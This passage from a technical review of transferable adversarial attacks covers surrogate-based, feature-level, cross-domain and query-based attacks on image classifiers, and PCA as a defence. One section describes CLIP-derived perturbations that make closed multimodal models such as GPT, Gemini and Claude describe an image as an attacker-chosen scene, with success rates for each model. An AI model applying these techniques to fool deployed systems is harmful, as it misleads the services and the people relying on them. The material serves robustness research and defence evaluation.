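‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ the smallest value, over all other labels j, of |f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖W_y − W_j‖

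The left side is how far the attack moves the features. It depends only on the public network, so an attacker can calculate it exactly. The private data affect only the right side. For instance, if the correct label scores 3 higher than the only other label and their weight vectors are 2 apart, the attack must move the features by more than 1.5 to change the prediction.

The theorem guarantees safety when the features barely move, but it doesn't prove that an attack succeeds when they move a lot. The condition is also so strict that almost no test image satisfied it when Nern and colleagues put new final layers on a network trained on ImageNet for two collections of small images.

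### Keeping the benefits of pretraining without the weights

Training from random weights nearly stopped the attack on the public model, but it cost 9 to 26 percentage points of accuracy compared with DELTA. Chin and colleagues designed Renofeation to avoid most of that loss. It has three parts:

1. The developer discards the public weights and starts from random ones.
2. During training on the private images, a penalty encourages the new model's features to match the public model's.
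3. The developer makes the match deliberately imperfect, by leaving out a random 10% of the features at each step and averaging the weights from different points in training.

The random start wasn't enough by itself. With feature matching but without the third part, the attack still succeeded on 7% to 61% of images, depending on the dataset. The full method lowered the attack's average success rate to 7%, compared with 74% for DELTA. Its accuracy was close to DELTA's on four of the five datasets and 6 points lower on the fifth, dogs. The accuracy gap generally widened when the researchers cut the training data to a third, which is a drawback for developers with small private collections.

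The stated budget of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than twelve times the commonly used 8/255. Changing every pixel that much would badly damage a photograph, yet models trained from scratch misclassified only 3% to 7% of the images. The attack may therefore have used much less than its full budget.

A more serious limit is that all the attacks were generated using the public model. An attacker who knew about Renofeation could collect similar images, apply the same procedure and use the resulting model as a surrogate. The results show how to make a model less like the public one it was built from, but they don't show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

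### Commercial vision services in 2022

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their weights, architectures and much of their training data private. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the systems of four such companies, Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. For object recognition, they trained surrogate models on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They varied the attack method, the surrogate's depth and how they trained it.

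Averaged over all these settings, Google's service misclassified 23.2% of the adversarial examples, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, which left faintly visible noise. An attacker who picks a method at random would expect these success rates. Mao and colleagues warn against using the averages to rank the companies, because they had to decide by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct.

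Public pretraining had a mixed effect here. Starting the surrogate from ImageNet weights lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points, but the share of images to which the service gave the surrogate's wrong label rose by about 2 points. When the task was classifying faces as male or female, pretraining made the attacks slightly more successful. These effects are much smaller than those on the retina model, perhaps because the services did not start from the same public weights.

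The low averages are weak evidence that private data protected the services, because much of the apparent protection in 2022 came from weak attacks. In another test, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. This method used no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on every service. Zhang and colleagues later reached 93.4% against Alibaba by training a smoother surrogate, even with a smaller perturbation limit of 16/255.

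### Attacks from CLIP on closed models in 2025 and 2026

Commercial models can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Attackers often try to fool them using CLIP, a family of public models trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. The attacker alters one image until its list is close to that of a second image, such as a picture of a street market. If the attack transfers, a closed commercial model describes the altered image as a street market, although to a person it still looks much like the original.

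Researchers usually score an attack by asking the closed model to describe both images. Another language model then rates how similar the descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold. This is a targeted test, so ordinary mistakes rarely count as successes.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches random crops of the picture to the chosen image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested M-Attack on newer models alongside its own O-Attack, which compares features from several late layers of CLIP instead of only the last. All the attacks in the table used the same three CLIP models as surrogates.

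| Attack | Threshold | Closed model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 2025 | 0.3 | GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | – | 95% |
| M-Attack, 2025 | 0.3 | Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | – | 78% |
| M-Attack, 2025 | 0.3 | Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | – | 29% |
| M-Attack, 2026 retest | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 | – | 16% | 28% | 29% |
| M-Attack, 2026 retest | 0.5 | Gemini 3.1 | – | 21% | 30% | 38% |
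| M-Attack, 2026 retest | 0.5 | Claude 4.6 | – | 4% | 38% | 43% |
| O-Attack, 2026 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 | – | 52% | 64% | 77% |
| O-Attack, 2026 | 0.5 | Gemini 3.1 | – | 53% | 67% | 81% |
| O-Attack, 2026 | 0.5 | Claude 4.6 | – | 40% | 63% | 82% |

In March 2025, Claude 3.5 looked well protected, with attacks succeeding only 5% of the time at the common budget of 8/255. Eighteen months later, a better attack built from the same public surrogates fooled its successor 40% of the time at that budget, under a stricter threshold for success. Across ten commercial models, O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% at 16/255. Two older attacks averaged 2.1% and 0.6% on the same models, so testing with only those would have made the models seem almost immune. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

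The success rates depend heavily on how closely the descriptions must match. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at stricter thresholds. At 0.8, M-Attack succeeded on 22.4% of images against GPT-4o and 2.1% against GPT-5.4, while the paper's own attack reached 54.3% and 17.7%. At 0.9, M-Attack's rates fell to 6.4% and 0.2%. Making a closed model miss the real content of a picture is much easier than making it closely describe another. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the same in 2025, when only 13% of their attacks on GPT-4o reproduced every keyword for the chosen image.

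None of these studies trained a surrogate on a closed model's data, so they can't compare attacks made with and without it. At 16/255, attacks without the private data already succeed about 80% of the time under the 0.5 threshold, so having the data could raise the success rate by at most about 20 percentage points. At 8/255, or under stricter thresholds, it could still make a large difference. The private data may also resemble CLIP's training data, since developers of large models probably collect many of the same web pages that supplied CLIP's images.

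A small test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, suggests that shared components still matter. The attack fooled a CLIP image encoder 82% of the time, a close relative of CLIP 52%, and two encoders from outside the CLIP family 45% and 39%. The paper describes these figures as preliminary and rounded. The encoders differ in both architecture and training data, so the drop can't be attributed to data alone, but it suggests that a developer who builds on CLIP itself gives the attacker a considerable advantage.

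The evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests because some of them share an experimental setup. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, uses the same three CLIP surrogates, image sources and budget as O-Attack. Results can also vary between versions of one product. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that its CLIP-based attack worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-4o.

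### Should developers avoid public parts and keep their designs secret?

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of medical systems to make their models harder to imitate. They recommend keeping the architecture, starting weights and training data secret, including the types of scanner and the names of any public collections. They also recommend using custom architectures, random starting weights and less public data, if accuracy doesn't suffer much. They recommend all these measures only as a supplement to explicit defences.

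The design changes can help even when the attacker knows about them. The retina model's AUC fell to 0.00 when the developer and attacker both used ImageNet weights, but only to 0.44 when both used random weights. The X-ray model also did better with random weights (0.48 compared with 0.31), but the tissue model did worse (0.41 compared with 0.61). Developers therefore need to test random weights on their own task before giving up pretraining.

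Training without ImageNet weights can greatly reduce accuracy. The retina model's AUC on unattacked images fell from 0.94 to 0.86 with a large training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with a small one. This loss would affect every patient, even if no one ever attacked the system. Renofeation might reduce the loss, but Chin and colleagues tested it on photographs, not medical images.

Secrecy is more fragile because most developers choose from a few popular architectures, and ImageNet is an easy first guess for the starting weights. An attacker may also copy a model's behaviour by querying it. Bortsova and colleagues' conclusion about private data assumes an outsider who can't obtain it, yet they expect some attackers to be healthcare providers or insurers who already work inside the system. They also cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on unprotected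 servers. A leaked training set is much harder to replace than a stolen password, because the hospital would have to collect and label thousands of new images and retrain the model.

Secrecy also makes a system harder to check. Bortsova and colleagues want developers to publish their evaluation methods and describe their evaluation data, so that others can judge whether the system is safe. This only partly solves the problem, because without details of the training data, outside researchers can't repeat the work, find out whether test patients also appeared in the training set, or see whether a hospital's own patients and scanners were represented. These are serious losses for a diagnostic system, and a good guess or a leak could remove the protection gained in return.

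Patient data usually have to stay private for legal and ethical reasons, so any protection they give requires no extra secrecy. Hiding the architecture and the origin of the weights is harder to justify. A developer can measure how much protection a leak would remove by attacking the system twice, once from a surrogate with different data and starting weights and once with full knowledge of the target, and comparing the results.

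## How can an attacker make up for missing training data?

A low success rate for one attack method doesn't mean better methods will also fail, as the attacks on closed commercial models showed. Standard attacks change an image until it crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, which depends on the surrogate's own classes and training images. If the target was trained on other data, its boundary is different, and much of the change doesn't help fool it. An attacker can instead aim at patterns that the two models are more likely to share, or use the target's outputs to correct the surrogate.

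Even with the same data, the details of an attack greatly affect how well it works. Jalwana and colleagues trained several perturbation generators against two-class surrogates. A large generator with a fixed noise pattern as its input lowered the accuracy of ImageNet targets by 10.7 percentage points. A generator with about half as many parameters and varying noise as its input lowered it by 20.5 points.

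Running an attack for more steps also helps. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on models with hidden weights, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran several targeted attacks beyond the usual 40 steps. One attack's success rate against a DenseNet-201 rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed many of the later successes against the target.

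### Attacking features instead of the final output

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, tested attacks between two subsets of ImageNet, A and B, with no images in common. Each subset has 15 broad classes, ten of which appear in both. "Bird" in A consists of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, and in B of house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels.

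Their attack works on the surrogate's intermediate layers, whose outputs describe the image before the network settles on a label. For each chosen layer, the attacker first trains a small classifier that estimates, from that layer's output alone, whether the image belongs to the label they want. They then look for the perturbation δ that maximises

Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ [ p_ℓ(t | x + δ) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖ ]

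Here t is the label the attacker wants, f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ, p_ℓ is the small classifier's estimate, and λ_ℓ and η are weights. The second term rewards moving the layer's output away from its original value. One version adds the usual loss at the final output. To choose the layers, the attacker tries the attack on a second model of their own, so they need no access to the target model.

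The table gives targeted success rates at a budget of 16/255, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a DenseNet-121 as the target. The rates cover only images that both models classified correctly before the attack.

| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Output layer only | Five inner layers | Five inner layers and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 21.4% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| A | B | 11.7% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
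| A | A | 19.2% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| B | A | 11.4% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 3.3% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 0.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

Using separate images cut the success rate of the strongest attack by 15 to 22 percentage points, but the choice of attack mattered more. The feature attack succeeded about three times as often without any of the target's images as the output-layer attack did with all of them.

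Using the surrogate's output layer helped the attack slightly when most classes matched, but hurt it when the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the target had 15. This fits the idea that the surrogate's decision boundaries help little against a model with very different classes. A surrogate with few classes also worked poorly for making the target predict a chosen label out of 1,000, although the same attack still made the target misclassify 59% of images.

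Every attack in the experiment ran for only ten steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap between the methods. Both subsets also came from ImageNet, so the results may not fully apply to datasets from other sources, which could differ in more than bird species.

### Choosing a stand-in for a missing class

A targeted attack seems impossible when the surrogate has no class for the label the attacker wants. In a follow-up study, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, the same group solved this with a proxy, a surrogate class that the target confuses with the wanted one:

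1. The attacker sends the target some unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes and records the labels it returns.
2. They look for a class that often receives the wanted label. For instance, a target without a "lizard" class may label many lizards "snake".
3. They alter a new image so that the surrogate's inner layers respond as they would to a lizard.
4. They submit the result and hope that the target labels it "snake".

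The first step needs a few ordinary queries but no confidence scores. An attacker who knows the target's label list might skip this step, because most of the matches were intuitive and changed little between target architectures.

The researchers divided 30 broad ImageNet classes between the surrogates and the targets in two ways. In the easier test, both groups got some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the harder one, the surrogates got all the dogs, and the targets got all the cats and road vehicles. The table gives the two best and two worst results from each test, averaged over six target architectures at 16/255.

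| Test | Wanted label | Proxy | Output-layer attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Harder | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 6.3% |
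| Harder | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |

Boats made a useless proxy even though the targets often labelled them "large vehicle". One possible reason is that a classifier must assign one of its labels even to an unfamiliar object, so a matching label may not reflect shared features. The attack's success also depended on the starting image. With lizards as the proxy, 84% of monkey images were classified as "snake" after the attack, but only 32% of clothing images were.

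An unusual label set protects some labels much better than others, and it protects less against untargeted attacks. Across all 21 pairs of wanted label and proxy, the feature attack made the target models misclassify between 42% and 76% of images.

The group also attacked models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. The attack succeeded 59.5% of the time when "mountain tent" stood in for "campsite", but only 6.6% of the time when "geyser" stood in for "hot spring". For each of the 20 labels tested, the models gave at least 75% of the altered images some wrong label. These datasets differ in purpose as well as content, which makes this a harder test for the attacker than the two ImageNet splits.

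### Carrying an attack from one domain to another

Some attackers have no images that resemble the target's. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) used unlabelled paintings, comics or chest X-rays to train a generator to fool a fixed classifier. The generator takes in any image and returns an altered version within the budget. Its loss compares the classifier's scores before and after the alteration, so the generator learns to cause a large change in the scores and not merely a low final score.

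An attacker who lacks the target's training images can use a model that has learned from them. Generators that never saw an ImageNet photograph during training reportedly achieved success rates as high as 99% on ImageNet photographs, but they had learned to fool classifiers that were trained on ImageNet, as the targets were.

A test more relevant to private datasets used a surrogate trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which the target, a ResNet-50, changed its predicted label.

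| Budget | Random noise | Generator trained on X-rays | Generator trained on comics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 33.7% |
| 16/255 | 25.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| 32/255 | 47.2% | 62.2% | 71.9% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the attacker with only X-rays did little better than random noise. Comics worked better with the same surrogate, perhaps because X-rays contain little of the texture that ImageNet models rely on. The success rates in the paper's conclusion, about 88% for X-rays and 72% for comics, come from the largest budget, at which noise alone changed 40% to 61% of the labels, depending on the target. If the X-ray model started from ImageNet weights, as many medical models do, even the attacker with only X-rays had some indirect help from ImageNet.

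Four years later, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, replaced the surrogate classifier with a feature extractor, which, like CLIP, turns images into lists of numbers instead of labels. They trained it on ImageNet to give similar lists for two altered copies of the same photograph. They also filtered out fine detail during training so that it would rely more on overall structure. The attack pushes an image's features at several layers as far as possible from their original values. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the target's classes.

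The targets were trained from random weights on four other datasets, which rules out shared ImageNet weights. Each figure is the average success rate over four target architectures at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Target's images | Momentum attack on an ImageNet classifier | Naseer and colleagues' generator | Feature-extractor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 35.2% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
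| Flowers | 16.8% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Birds | 18.3% | 57.4% | 81.6% |
| Food | 44.7% | 88.5% | 94.2% |

A developer who had tested the bird classifiers with only the momentum attack would have expected fewer than one attack in five to succeed. With the feature extractor, four in five succeeded, even though the attacker had no new information about the target.

Some of the successes may be errors the model would have made anyway, since Li, Wu and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. With a standard feature extractor, which made a poor surrogate, the attack still averaged 41% on food but only 7% on flowers. Such errors could therefore explain much of the food result, but not the gap between the momentum attack and the new one.

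The study describes the difference between the domains but doesn't measure it. A comic-book page looks less like an ImageNet photograph than a photograph of a flower does, yet attacks on the comic-book classifiers succeeded three times as often as attacks on the flower classifiers. As in the earlier linear example, how different the two datasets looked was a poor guide to how safe the target was.

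### Pushing an image out of its class

An attacker can also rely less on the surrogate by using the distribution of the images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, reasoned that any model will do badly on an image that no longer looks typical of its class. If p(x | y) is the probability density of images in class y, the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x | y) points towards more typical images, so an attacker should move the image in the opposite direction.

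Nobody knows p for real photographs, but a method called score matching gets round this. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate to bring its own gradient, ∇ₓ log q(y | x), closer to the unknown one, where q is the probability the surrogate gives to the correct label. The squared distance between the two gradients contains a term with the unknown p. Integration by parts removes p from that term and leaves, apart from a constant,

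E[ ‖∇ₓ log q(y | x)‖² + 2 · tr(∇ₓ² log q(y | x)) ]

The trace tr sums the second derivatives of log q with respect to each pixel value. Both terms depend only on the surrogate and the attacker's images, so the attacker can add this expression to the usual training loss. After this training, ordinary projected gradient descent on the surrogate moves images away from their class.

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, this raised the untargeted success rate from a ResNet-50 to a VGG-19 from 53.0% to 98.3%, and to a vision transformer from 3.8% to 58.5%. The surrogate and targets were all trained on ImageNet, so these figures don't directly measure success against models trained on private data. The attacker also needs many images. Zhu and colleagues used the full ImageNet training set, and the fine-tuning took about 160 hours on one GPU.

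They then attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, whose training data they did not know. The new surrogate fooled it on 86.6% of images, up from 50.6% with the original surrogate, and produced the chosen label on 48.6%, up from 8.2%. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the chosen label, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the service's list of answers, which is easier than making it the top answer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites a targeted success rate of only 18% for an earlier attack from ImageNet surrogates on Clarifai, another commercial service.

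Like the account based on non-robust features, this reasoning suggests that keeping training images private offers little protection if they come from the same distribution as the attacker's images. If the distributions differ, the attacker may move the image away from the wrong distribution. Zhu and colleagues did not test that case under controlled conditions.

*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) continues this line of work using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The attack takes gradients from a classifier built to guide such a model. This brings information about natural images into the attack with much less computation than an earlier diffusion-based method needed.

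Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, make their perturbation without any images. They start from random noise and, as a pattern develops, crop regions of it to use as training images. On ImageNet, the average fooling rate was higher than that of universal attacks made with real images. However, only this step is data-free. The attacker still needs a trained surrogate, whose weights may contain much of the information the missing images would have provided.

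### Letting the target label the attacker's data

An attacker who can query the target can learn from its answers much of what private training data would otherwise hide. Papernot and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only a label for each image. Their method has five steps:

1. The attacker collects a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
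2. They ask the target to label them.
3. They train a surrogate on these labels.
4. They copy each image and shift every pixel value slightly, in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the target's label.
5. They add the copies to the set and repeat from step 2.

The fourth step concentrates the queries where the surrogate's output is changing, which helps it learn the target's decision boundaries. Random noise did not work as a source of queries. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can stop the doubling early and add a fixed number of images per round. Doubling for three rounds and then adding 400 images in each of the next three reduces the total to 2,000.

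An attacker who started with 150 images from the MNIST test set fooled the target on 84.24% of adversarial examples, using perturbations of up to 0.3. With 100 digits that the researchers drew on a trackpad instead, the attacker succeeded on 78.72%. The success rate fell by less than six percentage points, even though the trackpad digits came from a different source and produced a less accurate surrogate. The target misclassified about 5% of unaltered test images, so its ordinary errors can explain little of either result.

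Papernot and colleagues also fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google, at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. They had trained all the hosted models themselves through the companies' services, so these tests did not involve the companies' own private data.

Suya and colleagues report that surrogates built this way fail on complex classification tasks. Newer methods that train a generator to produce the queries do better, but one of the best needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The model's owner could make that impractical by limiting or monitoring queries.

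An attacker often doesn't need to copy the whole model, because they can start with a transferred perturbation and use queries only to correct it. The 2021 study did this with a surrogate that had no classes in common with the target, using monkeys as a proxy for "mustelids", the weasel family. Targeted success rose from 24% with no queries during the attack to 61% after 500 and 81% after 1,000, compared with 30% after 1,000 for an attack that used queries alone.

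### What different attackers can see

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks by four properties: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much the target's answers reveal, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

A developer can control how much each answer reveals. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack in one comparison had a targeted success rate of about 20%, while attackers who saw every score succeeded almost every time. Revealing scores for only a few top labels is in principle an intermediate case, but only one published attack had been designed for it, so that attack's low success rate was weak evidence of safety.

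None of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues classified used plentiful data that only partly resembled the target's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, since an attacker can easily collect similar images online but can rarely sample from a private collection. The gap is partly due to their classification, which counts an attack that uses a ready-made surrogate as having no data of its own. Even so, this situation is one of the least studied.

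Leaked weights allow a white-box attack. They may also expose the private data, because an attacker can use model inversion to try to reconstruct representative training images. The table shows what protection remains in each case.

| What the attacker has | How they can use it | What a private dataset still protects |
|---|---|---|
| Public data from another domain | Train a generator or feature extractor and apply it to the target's inputs | Some inputs from untargeted attacks, with success ranging from 28% to 94% between tasks in the 2023 tests |
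| Related data for the same task | Attack shared features, using proxies for missing classes | Some inputs from targeted attacks, especially where no good proxy exists |
| Queries to the target | Train a surrogate on the answers, or correct a transferred perturbation | The images themselves, and the model only while the owner can keep queries scarce |
| Leaked weights | Take gradients from the target directly | Nothing against adversarial examples, and the images only if the attacker cannot reconstruct them |

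## Does preprocessing with principal component analysis block transferred attacks?

A developer who can't collect unusual training data can instead use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to change how the target model represents the data it has. PCA describes each image by a small number of broad patterns and discards the rest, including much of any perturbation that an attacker crafted on a model without PCA. But the attacker can also run PCA and limit the perturbation to changes that the target will keep.

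### How the method works

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values. To train a classifier on k numbers instead, the developer takes these steps:

1. Centre the data, by computing the average training image μ and subtracting it from every image.
2. Find the direction v₁ along which the images vary most, then the direction v₂, at right angles to v₁, along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the principal components.
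3. Keep the first k components and discard the others.
4. Describe each image x by its k coefficients, cᵢ = vᵢ · (x − μ), and train the classifier on them.

In use, every image goes through the same calculation, with the same μ and components. A fairly small k is often enough. On MNIST, 53 components account for 90% of the variance and 103 for 95%, according to *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022).

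The k coefficients no longer form a picture, so they don't suit a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. For such a network, the developer can rebuild a full-size image from them:

x̂ = μ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

The rebuilt image has 784 pixels again but contains no more information than the k coefficients. With either version, a change that lies entirely in the discarded directions does not affect the target.

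Bhagoji and colleagues studied both versions, and a gentler one they called anti-whitening, in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). Whitening is a common preprocessing step that divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, so all components vary equally. Anti-whitening instead exaggerates the differences, for example by multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation. If one component has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, the ratio of their standard deviations grows from 10 to 100.

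A classifier could undo this scaling by giving the weak components larger weights, but training methods often penalise large weights. The classifier therefore learns to rely less on the weak components, although it still receives them.

### How much of a perturbation survives

Suppose the target model keeps the leading 20 of MNIST's 784 principal components, and someone adds a random perturbation spread evenly over all 784 directions. On average, 20/784 of the perturbation's squared length lies in the kept directions, so about √(20/784) ≈ 16% of its length remains. The digits lose far less, because most of their variation lies in the leading components.

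How much of a transferred perturbation PCA removes depends on which directions the surrogate's gradient favours, because the perturbation isn't random. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, measured how the gradient is distributed over the principal components of CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. The first 300 components held 96.85% of the images' squared length but only 4% of the squared length of an ordinary DenseNet's gradient. The smallest perturbations that fooled the network had almost the same distribution over the components as its gradient. The table converts these shares of squared length into approximate lengths.

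| Perturbation | Components the target keeps | Length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random, MNIST | 20 of 784 | 16% |
| Random, MNIST | 80 of 784 | 32% |
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 300 of 3,072 | 31% |
| Along an ordinary DenseNet's gradient, CIFAR-10 | 300 of 3,072 | 20% |
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 800 of 3,072 | 51% |
| Along an ordinary DenseNet's gradient, CIFAR-10 | 800 of 3,072 | 52% |
| Any perturbation inside the kept components | Any number | 100% |

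With 300 components, PCA removes more of an ordinary attack than of random noise. With 800, that advantage has gone.

The last row shows the defence's weak point. An attacker who knows the components can project the surrogate's gradient onto them and use the whole L2 budget there. In the DenseNet example with 300 components, this makes the part of the perturbation that survives PCA about five times longer, without any retraining. An L-infinity budget takes more work, because the projection can concentrate the change on a few pixels. A white-box attacker doesn't need the projection step. PCA is linear, so the gradient of the complete target, including PCA, already lies within the kept components.

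PCA can still make a white-box attack harder if it removes directions that the classifier would have relied on too much. For example, suppose a linear classifier has the score 3a + 4b, where a is the coefficient of a kept component and b is that of a discarded one, and its boundary is at a score of 0. The L2 distance from an input to the boundary is the input's score divided by √(3² + 4²) = 5. Without b, the distance is 3a/3 = a.

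An input with a = 3 and b = 0.25 has a score of 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary. Dropping b increases the distance to 3. For an input with a = 2 and b = 1, the distance is 2 both before and after. With a = 1 and b = 1.75 it falls from 2 to 1. PCA helps in the first case because b had a large weight but contributed little to the correct answer. (A retrained classifier would also adjust its weights, which the example ignores.)

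### The tests of 2017

The final version of Bhagoji and colleagues' paper, from November 2017, covers neural networks and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with flat boundaries. The tasks were recognising MNIST digits and identifying human activities from smartphone sensors. The loss of accuracy was small. Keeping 80 components lowered an SVM's accuracy from 91.52% to 90.64% in the paper's table, although the text gives the loss as 0.22% in one place and about 1.2% in another.

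Bhagoji and colleagues report that the PCA defence was effective against the best attacks then known. In all their transfer tests, however, the attacker crafted adversarial examples on a surrogate without PCA. This is the easiest case for the defence, because the attack can put most of its perturbation into directions that the target discards. They also tested white-box attackers who knew about the defence, and found that it roughly doubled the resources these attackers needed but did not prevent their attacks.

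Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested an earlier version of the defence more severely. Their attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i ≠ t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here t is the label the attacker wants, Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, and c balances the size of the change against its effect. The attacker chooses κ, the margin by which t should win. With κ = 0, the altered input only just crosses the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes it further past the boundary, which also helps it transfer.

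One test used 26 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 100 units and keeping between 9 and 784 principal components of the input. Networks with more than 25 components were at least 97% accurate. The network with 25 was the hardest to fool, requiring a perturbation nearly three times as large as the network with all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended standard convolutional network, and less accurate.

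That comparison changes the architecture as well as the preprocessing, so Carlini and Wagner also trained convolutional networks on images rebuilt from their principal components. These networks reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components but were no harder to attack than an ordinary convolutional network. PCA made the fully connected network more robust, by a factor similar to the one Bhagoji and colleagues reported, but switching to a convolutional network improved robustness more, and adding PCA to that network gave no further benefit.

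All of these attacks were white-box. Their success rules out PCA as protection for a model whose weights have leaked, but it doesn't show how often an attack from a surrogate would succeed. A target can be easy to fool with its own gradients and still resist many transferred examples. The tests do show that perturbations within the kept components can fool the target. Whether an attacker without the target's weights can find them depends on how well a surrogate's gradients match the target's within those components.

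MNIST also makes PCA look more useful than it is. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial examples by their unusually large coefficients on the components with the least variance. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the border of the images, where the pixels are almost always 0. The last 74 components lie mainly on those border pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so an ordinary attack that alters the border is easy to detect. An attacker could avoid detection by changing only the leading components. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

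### Later tests with images and sensor data

Al-Najjar and Megyeri tested PCA with white-box attacks that took gradients through the preprocessing. They trained fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and attacked them with 100 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starts. For comparison, they trained networks whose first layer was either learned freely or a fixed random projection to the same number of values.

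The PCA networks were more robust than both, so reducing the number of inputs doesn't explain the benefit by itself, and the choice of directions matters too. Robustness also depended on the number of components, peaking at an intermediate value, most visibly on Fashion-MNIST. With very few components, accuracy on unaltered images also fell, particularly in networks without hidden layers.

They then added adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. PCA improved robustness to L2 attacks and to L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Against L-infinity attacks, the kind used in training, the networks with PCA did about as well as those without. The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims an improvement under all three norms for both kinds of training. It also recommends rebuilt images for convolutional networks, but the experiments include none, and Carlini and Wagner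 had found no benefit for such networks.

Li, Cheng and colleagues applied PCA only to the training images, rebuilding them from the leading components. The trained model then classified ordinary images with no preprocessing. This shifts the distribution of the training data, but an incoming perturbation still reaches the network intact. The aim is for the network to learn to ignore the weak components. In one version, they also replaced the next ten components with strong random noise, which makes those components useless for predicting the label.

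The table gives results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 under a white-box L2 attack.

| Training images | Error on ordinary images | Average perturbation needed | Share of the gradient's squared length in the first 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.92% | 0.090 | 4.0% |
| First 800 components | 6.97% | 0.160 | 24.4% |
| First 300 components | 11.71% | 0.256 | 71.3% |
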